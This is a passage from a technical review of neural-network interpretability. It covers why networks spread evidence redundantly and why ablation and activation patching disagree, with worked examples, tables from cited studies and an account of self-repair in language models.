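Dropout looks like a more direct cause. It removes a random selection of units and their connections at each training step, so training favours weights that give a low loss even when parts are missing. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe the aim in *Dropout* as preventing units from "co-adapting too much", or becoming useful only in particular combinations.

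In a linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability of dropping an input. Dropout sets input xⱼ to zero with probability q and otherwise divides it by 1 − q, which keeps its average at xⱼ and gives it a variance of xⱼ²q/(1 − q). If the model predicts y with squared error, its average loss on one example is

(y − Σwⱼxⱼ)² + [q/(1 − q)] Σwⱼ²xⱼ²

The first term is the loss without dropout. The second is an L2 penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the squared size of its input. Identical copies have identical inputs, so dropout also favours giving each copy a weight of c/n. The factor q/(1 − q) is 1/9 when q is 0.1 and 1 when q is 0.5. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) allows each weight its own probability αⱼ of being kept. The factor then becomes 1/αⱼ − 1, so weights that are dropped more often get a heavier penalty.

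*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) extends the result to logistic regression, where it holds approximately. Each example's penalty is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the class. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when the prediction is 99% confident. A feature adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its value is zero. A rare feature that makes the prediction confident whenever it appears can therefore keep a large weight.

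Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On examples with an active informative feature, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for a plain L2 penalty. Dropout can thus leave a detector heavily dependent on a single rare, informative feature in the few examples where it appears.

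### How much of a layer is enough?

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues measured how widely image classifiers spread information across a layer. They randomly picked neurons from the layer before the output in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a linear probe on those neurons alone for a different image task and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

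Their measure of redundancy is 1 − f/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest size at which random subsets of them keep, on average, a chosen share of the full accuracy. They estimated f from five random subsets at each of several sizes. The table gives the fraction of neurons that a new probe can do without and still keep 90% of the full accuracy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 kinds of object, Flowers has 102 kinds of flower, and Pets has 37 breeds of cat and dog.

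| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The same layer can be very redundant for one task and much less so for another. In ResNet50, a random tenth of the neurons is enough for CIFAR-10, but four fifths are needed for Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. If so, a detector with only two classes might need very few, although they did not test one.

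For CIFAR-10, all six networks need between about 100 and 200 neurons, so the wider layers have more surplus neurons. To test the effect of width more directly, Nanda and colleagues compared versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers. Redundancy decreased as the layer shrank, and with only eight neurons, new probes needed more than 90% of the layer.

These results show that small random sets of neurons are enough when a new probe is trained on them. An existing detector that reads the whole layer could still fail if it lost most of its inputs. Removing neurons also lowers accuracy mainly in a few classes, so the average understates the loss in those classes.

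Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, produced the most redundant networks. Nanda and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the similarities between inputs in one set of activations match those in another. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, a random 10% of the neurons scored over 0.9 against the full layer. Two separate random samples of 10% scored about 0.8 against each other, while the ordinary ResNet50 needed samples of 20% to reach that score.

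One possible reason is that spreading weight over copies of a feature makes a linear detector more robust to some adversarial changes to its input. If an adversary can change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the margin falls by at most ε√(Σwⱼ²), where wⱼ are the detector's weights, and spreading weight over copies reduces this loss. If the adversary can instead change every input value by up to ε, the margin falls by at most εΣ|wⱼ|, which stays the same however the weight is divided among copies. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy after training against the first kind of change than the second. This evidence is only suggestive, because the changes were to pixels rather than to the neurons in the final layer, and the strengths of the two kinds of change are hard to compare.

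Dropout made almost no difference to redundancy in eight versions of ResNet50 that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in the final layer, though they had expected higher rates to increase it. A ninth version, trained with a penalty on correlations between neurons, was about as redundant as the rest, but they tried only one strength of that penalty. The results show at least that redundancy doesn't require dropout, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that it may be inevitable in a wide enough layer.

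### Memorised labels leave less to spare

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) linked redundancy to what a network learns. The researchers trained image classifiers on correct labels and on partly or wholly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. When they set more and more units to zero in random order, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy on their training images sooner. Morcos and colleagues argue that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something in use. The averaging argument gives a compatible reason, since images with shuffled labels have no shared cues that could support the same answer.

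The pattern also appeared in networks trained on correctly labelled data. Among 200 such networks with the same architecture, the five that generalised best to new images withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst. These networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that redundancy itself improves generalisation.

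Morcos and colleagues also expected dropout to have a limited effect, because a network needs only enough copies to survive the dropout rate used in training. They tested rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Accuracy held up until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate. After that, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly. Networks trained on correct labels were much more robust, about equally at all three rates, which agrees with the later ResNet50 result. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over a batch of examples, had a clearer effect. Networks trained with it were consistently more robust to deletion than those trained without it.

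The 2018 paper is better known for its claim that units that respond selectively to one class are no more important than others. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for small networks when they ranked units from all layers together. But within a single layer, more selective units tended to matter more, at least in networks with the ReLU activation function. They also describe other researchers' experiment on the image classifier AlexNet, in which deleting the ten units most informative about a class cut that class's detection probability by more than 40% on average. The performance of a detector for one property is more like detection of a single class than average accuracy over many classes.

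### Can sparse training concentrate the evidence?

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in a way that discourages spreading a concept over many parts. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero by keeping only the largest ones after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many channels uses up scarce connections.

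The models predict Python code, and each of 20 test tasks is a choice between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected nodes (single neurons or channels) that can still do the task when everything else is held at its average value. At equal overall loss, circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. One circuit for the quotation-mark task has 12 nodes and nine connections. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

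Extra width was associated with more redundancy in dense networks, but widening these sparse models while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved their predictions and made their circuits smaller. A wide layer has room for redundant copies, but making them probably also takes many connections.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison with small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models lacked it. But the search for circuits was unreliable. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that could perform a nonsensical task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The real task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes.

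A search for a circuit can find a small one even when the model spreads its evidence over many nodes. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, so if many nodes each add a little evidence and the search deletes most of them, the final rescaling can amplify what remains. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. Drori mostly replaced deleted nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, so the problem may be milder in the original study.

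Deleting single weights provides evidence that doesn't depend on this search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed one weight at a time in two sparse and two dense models. The sparse models had a substantial group of weights whose removal changed the average loss by at least 0.0001. The dense models had hardly any, and the sample from one of them, Pythia-70m, contained none. These effects are tiny compared with the sparse models' total losses of 2.3 and 3.0, but they show that the sparse models depend more on individual weights.

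Some duplication remains even in sparse models. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal to one channel. Setting the second layer's contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's raised it by only 0.0007. The second layer mostly repeats the first layer's information, but the added signal strength still lowers the loss. Sparse training seems to concentrate the evidence, though probably by less than the sixteenfold figure suggests. It also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability, so existing detectors are unlikely to have been trained this way.

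### Which causes have experiments tested?

The evidence on dropout, batch normalisation, shuffled labels and sparse weights is direct, because researchers trained networks differently and then measured what the networks could lose. The evidence on width is nearly as direct, because the narrow versions of ResNet50 all came from one public release. The comparison of adversarial and ordinary training is less well controlled, because the two versions of ResNet50 came from different sources and may differ in other ways. However, Nanda and colleagues report the same trend across architectures, including WideResNet50-2, for which both versions came from one research group. They also found more redundancy in vision transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet, but that data differs in content as well as size.

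The argument that weight decay spreads evidence across deep networks is still theoretical. Amjad and colleagues trained networks with and without weight decay, but they studied which neurons matter, not how redundancy changes. The effect of scale is also uncertain. The larger vision-language models depended less on their strongest head, but this may be only because they had bigger margins.

The averaging argument is probably the most general explanation, but it has only been tested indirectly here. Shuffling labels removes the shared cues and reduces redundancy, but it also forces the network to memorise. A direct test would be to train networks on data with a known number of independent cues and measure how many parts each network could lose.

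## Why do removing a part and transplanting it give different answers?

In the clinical model of *Characterize Then Distill*, deletion and transplanting gave different answers about which heads carry a decision. Such disagreements are common and can occur even when both experiments are sound, because deleting a part and transplanting it change the network in different ways. In simple cases, one can calculate how much the results should differ.

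### The counterfactual test of causation

Deleting a part tests whether the effect would still occur without it. David Hume defined a cause this way in 1748, and David Lewis made the idea precise in 1973. On Lewis's account, one event causally depends on another if it would have happened with the other but not without it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that most causal research on neural networks takes this test for granted, although it has well-known failures.

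Lewis's test fails in cases of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for the effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have shattered if either rock had been missing, so by Lewis's test neither rock broke it. The test also fails in cases of preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's finds no bottle to hit. Suzy's rock alone shattered the bottle, but the test doesn't count it as the cause because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it.

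*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) distinguishes overdetermining causes, which contribute without being necessary, from preempted causes, which are prevented from contributing. Among the small detectors described earlier, the nine copies of one cue illustrate overdetermination, and the main part with its backup illustrates preemption.

Mueller considers preemption the easier case to detect. Deleting single parts should reveal the main part, and repeating the search without it should reveal the backup. This works only if the backup is imperfect, because if the backup takes over completely, deleting the main part leaves the output unchanged and the search finds neither. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part, which makes the backup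 hard to find in any case.

The but-for test also depends on which alternatives it allows. A factor is a "but-for" cause if some available change to it would have prevented the outcome. In one of Dyrkolbotn's examples, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, her action passes the test, because Jane's half dose would not have killed him. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, neither action passes, because two halves are still lethal. The replacement value in an ablation plays the same role as Julie's alternatives.

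Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of redundant parts usually add up, so each part makes a small but measurable contribution. In the vision-language models, for example, deleting single heads reduced the margins without changing the answer. But a part's contribution can be very hard to measure when something downstream saturates. If two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one barely changes the third.

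### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Patching can find some causes that deletion misses, provided the clean and corrupted inputs lead to different decisions. Noising copies a part's activation from the corrupted input into the clean run, and denoising does the reverse.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two procedures find different parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025) extend this to three kinds of gate, which differ in how a component combines the signals sent to it. An AND gate is active only if all its senders are active, an OR gate is active if at least one is, and an ADDER gate sums its senders' contributions.

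Suppose a gate has two senders, both active on the clean input and inactive on the corrupted one. The table shows the gate's output in four runs. Each sender of the ADDER gate contributes ½.

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one sender corrupted | Corrupted run, one sender restored | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Corrupting one sender of the OR gate changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. Noising one part at a time therefore misses both senders. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. With the AND gate, noising finds both senders and denoising misses them, because restoring one leaves the output at 0 while the other is still corrupted. Both procedures find the senders of the ADDER gate.

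Most automated searches for circuits use noising, and some permanently discard each part if corrupting it makes no difference. At an OR gate, such a search discards whichever sender it tries first. The second sender is then necessary, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one of two interchangeable parts, and the search order determines which. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that circuits varied more across random seeds when the search used only noising than when it combined noising with denoising.

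Chen and colleagues also used the two procedures to label connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They assigned connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. To check the labels, they deleted one or two connections into the same receiving component. Deleting two did about as much damage as deleting one at AND gates, but much more at ADDER gates. Deleting one connection at an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak evidence because noising had already missed those connections.

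The connections into an OR gate nearly always came from components with the same function, which supports the idea that these components are redundant, while those into an AND gate usually came from components with different functions. The number of gates of each kind is less reliable. One type of search found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, and another found mostly ADDER connections. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled as AND, so Chen and colleagues had both searches keep a similar number.

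### Contrast and level

Patching and deletion can disagree even when there are no gates and the parts simply add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a detector whose score is a sum. Suppose that part i writes a fixed direction into the residual stream, multiplied by an amount αᵢ(x) that depends on the input x. If βᵢ is the effect of one unit of that direction on the score, the part contributes βᵢαᵢ(x). The two interventions then change the score on input B as follows:

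patching part i from A into B: βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

deleting part i on B: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

Patching measures the part's contrast between two inputs, and deletion measures its level on one input.

Suppose a detector has three equal parts and a threshold of zero. Each part contributes +1 on input A and −0.4 on input B.

| Input and intervention | Score | Decision changes? |
|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 3 | |
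| A, one part deleted | 2 | no |
| A, one part patched from B | 1.6 | no |
| B, intact | −1.2 | |
| B, one part deleted | −0.8 | no |
| B, one part patched from A | 0.2 | yes |

Deleting any one part leaves the decision unchanged on both inputs, yet patching any one part from A into B can flip the decision on B. The patch has a larger effect because it replaces a contribution of −0.4 with one of +1, a change of 1.4, while deletion only removes the −0.4. This can happen without any other part responding, so a disagreement between the two tests isn't evidence of self-repair.

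Whether patching one part flips the decision depends on the margin. If each part contributed −0.6 on B, the intact score would be −1.8, and patching one part would raise it only to −0.2. More generally, if each of n equal parts contributes a on A and −b on B, patching one part from A into B flips the decision only if a is greater than (n − 1)b.

Deletion can also have the larger effect. Suppose the detector has a fourth part that contributes −2 on every input, and a constant of +2 that cancels it. The scores are still 3 and −1.2. Patching the fourth part changes nothing, because it contributes the same amount to both scores. Replacing it with zero raises the score on B to 0.8 and flips the decision, even though the part carries no information about which input the detector received. So neither measure sets an upper or lower limit on the other.

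The size of the disagreement depends on the replacement value. Replacing αᵢ(B) with any value r changes the score by βᵢ(r − αᵢ(B)), so patching and deletion are the same operation with different values of r. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* similarly places zero, mean and resample ablation at data-dependent points on one axis. If A and B are equally common, each of the three equal parts contributes 0.3 on average. Replacing one with its average moves the score on B by 0.7, half as much as the patch. Replacing the constant fourth part with its average changes nothing. Mean ablation should therefore agree with patching more closely than zero ablation does, at least in an additive detector.

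Khemais presents the disagreement as one between changing activations in a single run and changing the network's weights. But the same paper also shows that removing a direction from one component's output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the component's output and recomputing everything after it. The answer depends on the value that replaces the original, not on whether the researcher edits weights or activations.

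Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values from a list of pairs. A query could show either the real key or a disguised one, which the network had to translate first. In a test on 20 pairs, patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two kinds of query flipped 85% of the answers. Ablating the relevant directions at the same site left 57% of the answers correct. The site is less necessary than the patching result suggests, but it isn't redundant in any strong sense, because the network got 43% of the answers wrong without those directions.

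The patch also overshot slightly. Its median recovery, the fraction of the score difference between the two inputs that it restored, was 1.043. Khemais interprets a recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, but this doesn't follow from the additive model. In the three-part example, one patch restores 1.4 of a difference of 4.2, a recovery of only one third. In an additive detector, patching a single part can give a recovery above 1 only if the contrasts of the other parts sum to a value with the opposite sign.

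### A test on a pretrained model

In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais compared the two measures in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and each of the five tests used a pair of sentences with the two people's roles swapped. For each pair, a greedy search over the model's 336 attention heads and 28 MLP layers selected six sites. Khemais then patched all six sites together from one sentence into the other, and separately set all six to zero.

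| Names | Recovery from patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Difference between A and B left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

The third column is the absolute difference between the patching recovery and the effect of ablation on sentence A, and ranges from 0.224 to 0.852. The two measures clearly diverge in a real model, but the theorem doesn't predict how large the gap should be, so this is not a precise test of it. An absolute difference also doesn't show which effect was larger. The search chose sites where patching worked, so high recoveries were expected, but it did not select for large ablation effects.

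The last column is more informative because an additive model predicts its values. Under that model, if patching six sites restores the whole difference between two inputs, the sites must carry the whole difference, and deleting them from both inputs should leave none. More generally, the remaining difference should equal one minus the recovery, if the recovery is at most 1. For Anna and Mike that would be 0, but ablation left 76% of the difference in place. It also left much more than predicted for the next three pairs in order of recovery, and somewhat more for Lucy and Sam (0.396 against a predicted 0.327). The difference between contrast and level can't account for this, so the effect of the six sites must depend on what the rest of this network is doing.

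### Pure effects and interactions

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence using causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for dividing a cause's total effect among the paths it takes. Their calculation needs four runs of the network. Let Y(A, B) be the score when one part has its activation from input B and everything that bypasses the part comes from input A. Later layers recompute their output from this mixture. Y(A, A) and Y(B, B) are then the two ordinary runs, and with A as the clean input,

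pure indirect effect = Y(B, A) − Y(B, B)

natural indirect effect = Y(A, A) − Y(A, B)

interaction = Y(A, A) − Y(A, B) − Y(B, A) + Y(B, B)

Denoising gives the pure indirect effect and noising gives the natural one. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the third, so

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

A negative interaction means the part matters less when the rest of the network has the clean input. For one sender of the OR gate in the earlier table, the pure effect is 1, the natural effect is 0 and the interaction is −1. For the AND gate, these values are 0, 1 and +1. For the ADDER gate, both effects are ½ and the interaction is 0.

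The interaction vanishes if switching between the inputs changes only the part, or only what bypasses it. It also vanishes if the later computation simply adds their effects, as a linear detector does. For a smooth network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in the part‖ × ‖change in the bypass‖ × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

Curvature here means the size of the second derivatives, which are zero for a linear function. The bound contains a product of two changes, whereas the indirect effects shrink roughly in proportion to the change in the part alone. So when the two inputs are very similar, the interaction should be small even compared with the effects, and noising and denoising should rank the parts in nearly the same order.

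The experiments mostly agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models twice, once by the effect of removing each head and once by the effect of transplanting it. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
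| Name completion, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name completion, with no name repeated in the corrupted text | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name completion, with no name repeated in the corrupted text | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two name-completion rows for GPT-2 small use the same model and task and differ only in the corrupted input, yet the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509. A ranking of heads therefore depends partly on which corrupted input the researcher chooses.

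Noising and denoising each undervalue some heads, so neither ranking is simply the correct one. On name completion with no repeated name, the head in GPT-2 small with the largest pure effect (2.575 logits) has an interaction of −2.281. Its natural effect is therefore only 0.294, twelfth among the 144 heads, so noising makes it look minor. Denoising undervalues nine heads that help the model find or use a repeated name. The corrupted text doesn't contain a repeated name, so restoring any of these heads alone achieves little. All nine are among the top 26 heads by natural effect, but only one is by pure effect.

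The sign of an interaction doesn't identify its cause. An OR gate produces a negative interaction, but so can other arrangements, because the calculation treats the rest of the network as a single block. Several heads with negative interactions had about the same effect whether or not the heads they supposedly back up were present.

Researchers could easily overlook these problems if they tested their methods only on artificial networks. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, producing networks whose workings are known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 such networks, interactions were below 0.00001 for every part and every pair of inputs. A method that relies on noising alone could do well on those networks and still miss important parts of a trained network.

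### How a threshold imitates a gate

The three parts of the detector contribute to its score without interacting. Patching one part changes the score by 1.4 in either direction, so both indirect effects are 1.4. If Y is instead the decision, with 1 for a positive score and 0 for a negative one, the four runs give 1, 1, 1 and 0, which is the OR row of the gate table. If B is the clean input and Y is 1 for a negative score, the same parts give the AND row. Their contributions still only add, but they look like an OR gate in the first case and an AND gate in the second because the margin on A (3) is larger than the margin on B (1.2).

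This helps explain why patching Blicharz and Grunwald's detector flipped more human texts than AI texts. Their probe is linear, so the effects of the patched neurons on the log-odds add up without interacting. For any pair of texts, patching from the AI text into the human one therefore moves the log-odds as far as patching the other way. If the pairs were comparable in both directions, human texts probably flipped more often because they started closer to the decision boundary, not because the signal is easier to add than to remove. Their ablation was also a weaker intervention than their patches, because with equal numbers of human and AI texts, setting the neurons to their averages moves a typical text only about half as far as patching does.

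### What each test measures

Deletion sets a part to a value that the researcher treats as neutral and tests whether the decision survives. Noising does the same with the value the part would have on another input. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted input, restores the part's original value, and tests whether this is enough to overturn the opposite decision while the paths around the part still carry the corrupted input. In a redundant detector, the decision can easily survive deleting or noising a part even when restoring that part is enough to overturn the opposite decision.

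Ablation and patching can even point to different places in a network. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching in layer 6. An AND arrangement could produce this pattern if the early head is necessary but needs others to restore the output. A head with a high level and a low contrast could produce it too. On one of the datasets, the two tests agreed for the heads numbered 0 and 1, with both effects peaking in layers 12 and 13.

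Mueller recommends both removing activations and injecting them, since each can reveal causes that the other misses. The results are easier to compare if the researcher also reports the intact margins, the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes the last three as often left implicit. Even using both methods can miss a redundant group. If three parts feed a component that needs any two of them, corrupting one part leaves two active, and restoring one part to a corrupted run leaves two inactive. Neither intervention changes the output, so only an experiment on two parts at once would reveal the group.

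## Do other parts compensate when one is removed?

A redundant detector can survive a deletion in two ways. In passive redundancy, the surviving parts contribute exactly what they did before, and their evidence is enough to give the same answer, as in the nine-cue detector. In self-repair, at least one surviving part changes its contribution and offsets some of the loss, as in the example of the main part and its backup. When self-repair occurs, a part's contribution to the intact network can be a poor guide to what it does after the deletion.

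A part can respond to a deletion only if the deleted part affects its input, so self-repair cannot occur in a linear probe on stored activations. When Blicharz and Grunwald write that the remaining BERT neurons "compensate" for the deleted ones, they can only mean passive redundancy.

### How to measure self-repair

Apart from the final rescaling, the logit of the correct next word is a sum with one term per component. A head's own term is its direct effect, which leaves out whatever later components do with the head's output. If those components stayed the same, removing the head would lower the logit by exactly its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the departure from this:

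self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the logit and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. In the paper's example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network offsets 60% of the loss.

A decision with a large margin can survive the removal of one part without any self-repair, so researchers have to look at scores rather than decisions to tell self-repair from passive redundancy.

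The measure is also a net figure. Some later components may rely on the removed head and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, while others make up for the loss. If these effects cancel out, the measure is zero even though many components have changed.

### Completing a sentence with a name

The best-documented case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

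Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this information to steer three late heads, the name movers, away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and raise the logit for her name. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to Mary but lower that logit.

The researchers removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept the information that a sentence contains names but not which one is repeated. When they removed the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy Mary's name to the output.

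*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this response on its own set of sentences, where the margin averaged 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

That last figure is evidence that the contributions of these heads depend on one another, because the excess appears in the margin itself. In the nine-cue detector, the excess came only from the threshold.

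The paper also tested whether the backups' response caused the recovery. It removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact network. Freezing them lowered the margin by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. (Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, but with an uncertainty of 0.37.) The backups' response therefore contributes to the recovery, but about two thirds of the original margin remains without it. The 0.57 drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, so other components probably adjust when the backups can't.

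### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar response in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the attention output of a whole layer with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They compared every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer before and after the replacement.

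In the worked examples in "The Hydra Effect", ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads. Many late MLP layers also compensated. They lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer in the intact network, and lowered it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23, a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. At that depth, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less, and hardly any came from attention layers taking over.

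Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backups. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and the second ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and averaged the effects over a million tokens from the model's training data. For many heads, this harmed the model's predictions less than the head's direct effect implied.

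The amount of repair varies widely around these averages. When the same head was removed, the network made up for almost none of the head's direct effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where the removal improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

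One involves no other head or MLP layer. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer all read the same input, so nothing comes after a head in the last layer except the final layer normalisation. This step divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. If removing a last-layer head changes the factor to S′, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

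A head with a large direct effect often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the vector shorter, so S′ is smaller than S, and dividing by S′ instead of S amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% rescaling offsets 38% of the loss because it applies to the remaining logit of 9.5, which is much larger than the 0.5 removed.

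The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was an average, and 100% when it was zero.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the head's direct effect. In the earlier example, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the repair. They also had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they advise treating the figure as a rough indication.

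Rescaling can make a deletion look less harmful, but it normally can't change which of two answers the model prefers, because it multiplies both logits by the same positive factor and so changes the size of the margin but not its sign. Rescaling also explains little of the backups' response in GPT-2 small. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation factors at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

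### Parts that stop opposing

Rushing and Nanda call their other mechanism anti-erasure. It involves late MLP layers that lower the logit of the preferred answer. Suppose an early component raises that logit by x, and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7x, for a net increase of 0.3x. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one no longer lowers the logit, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This counts as self-repair of 0.7x, although no other component has taken over the removed one's role.

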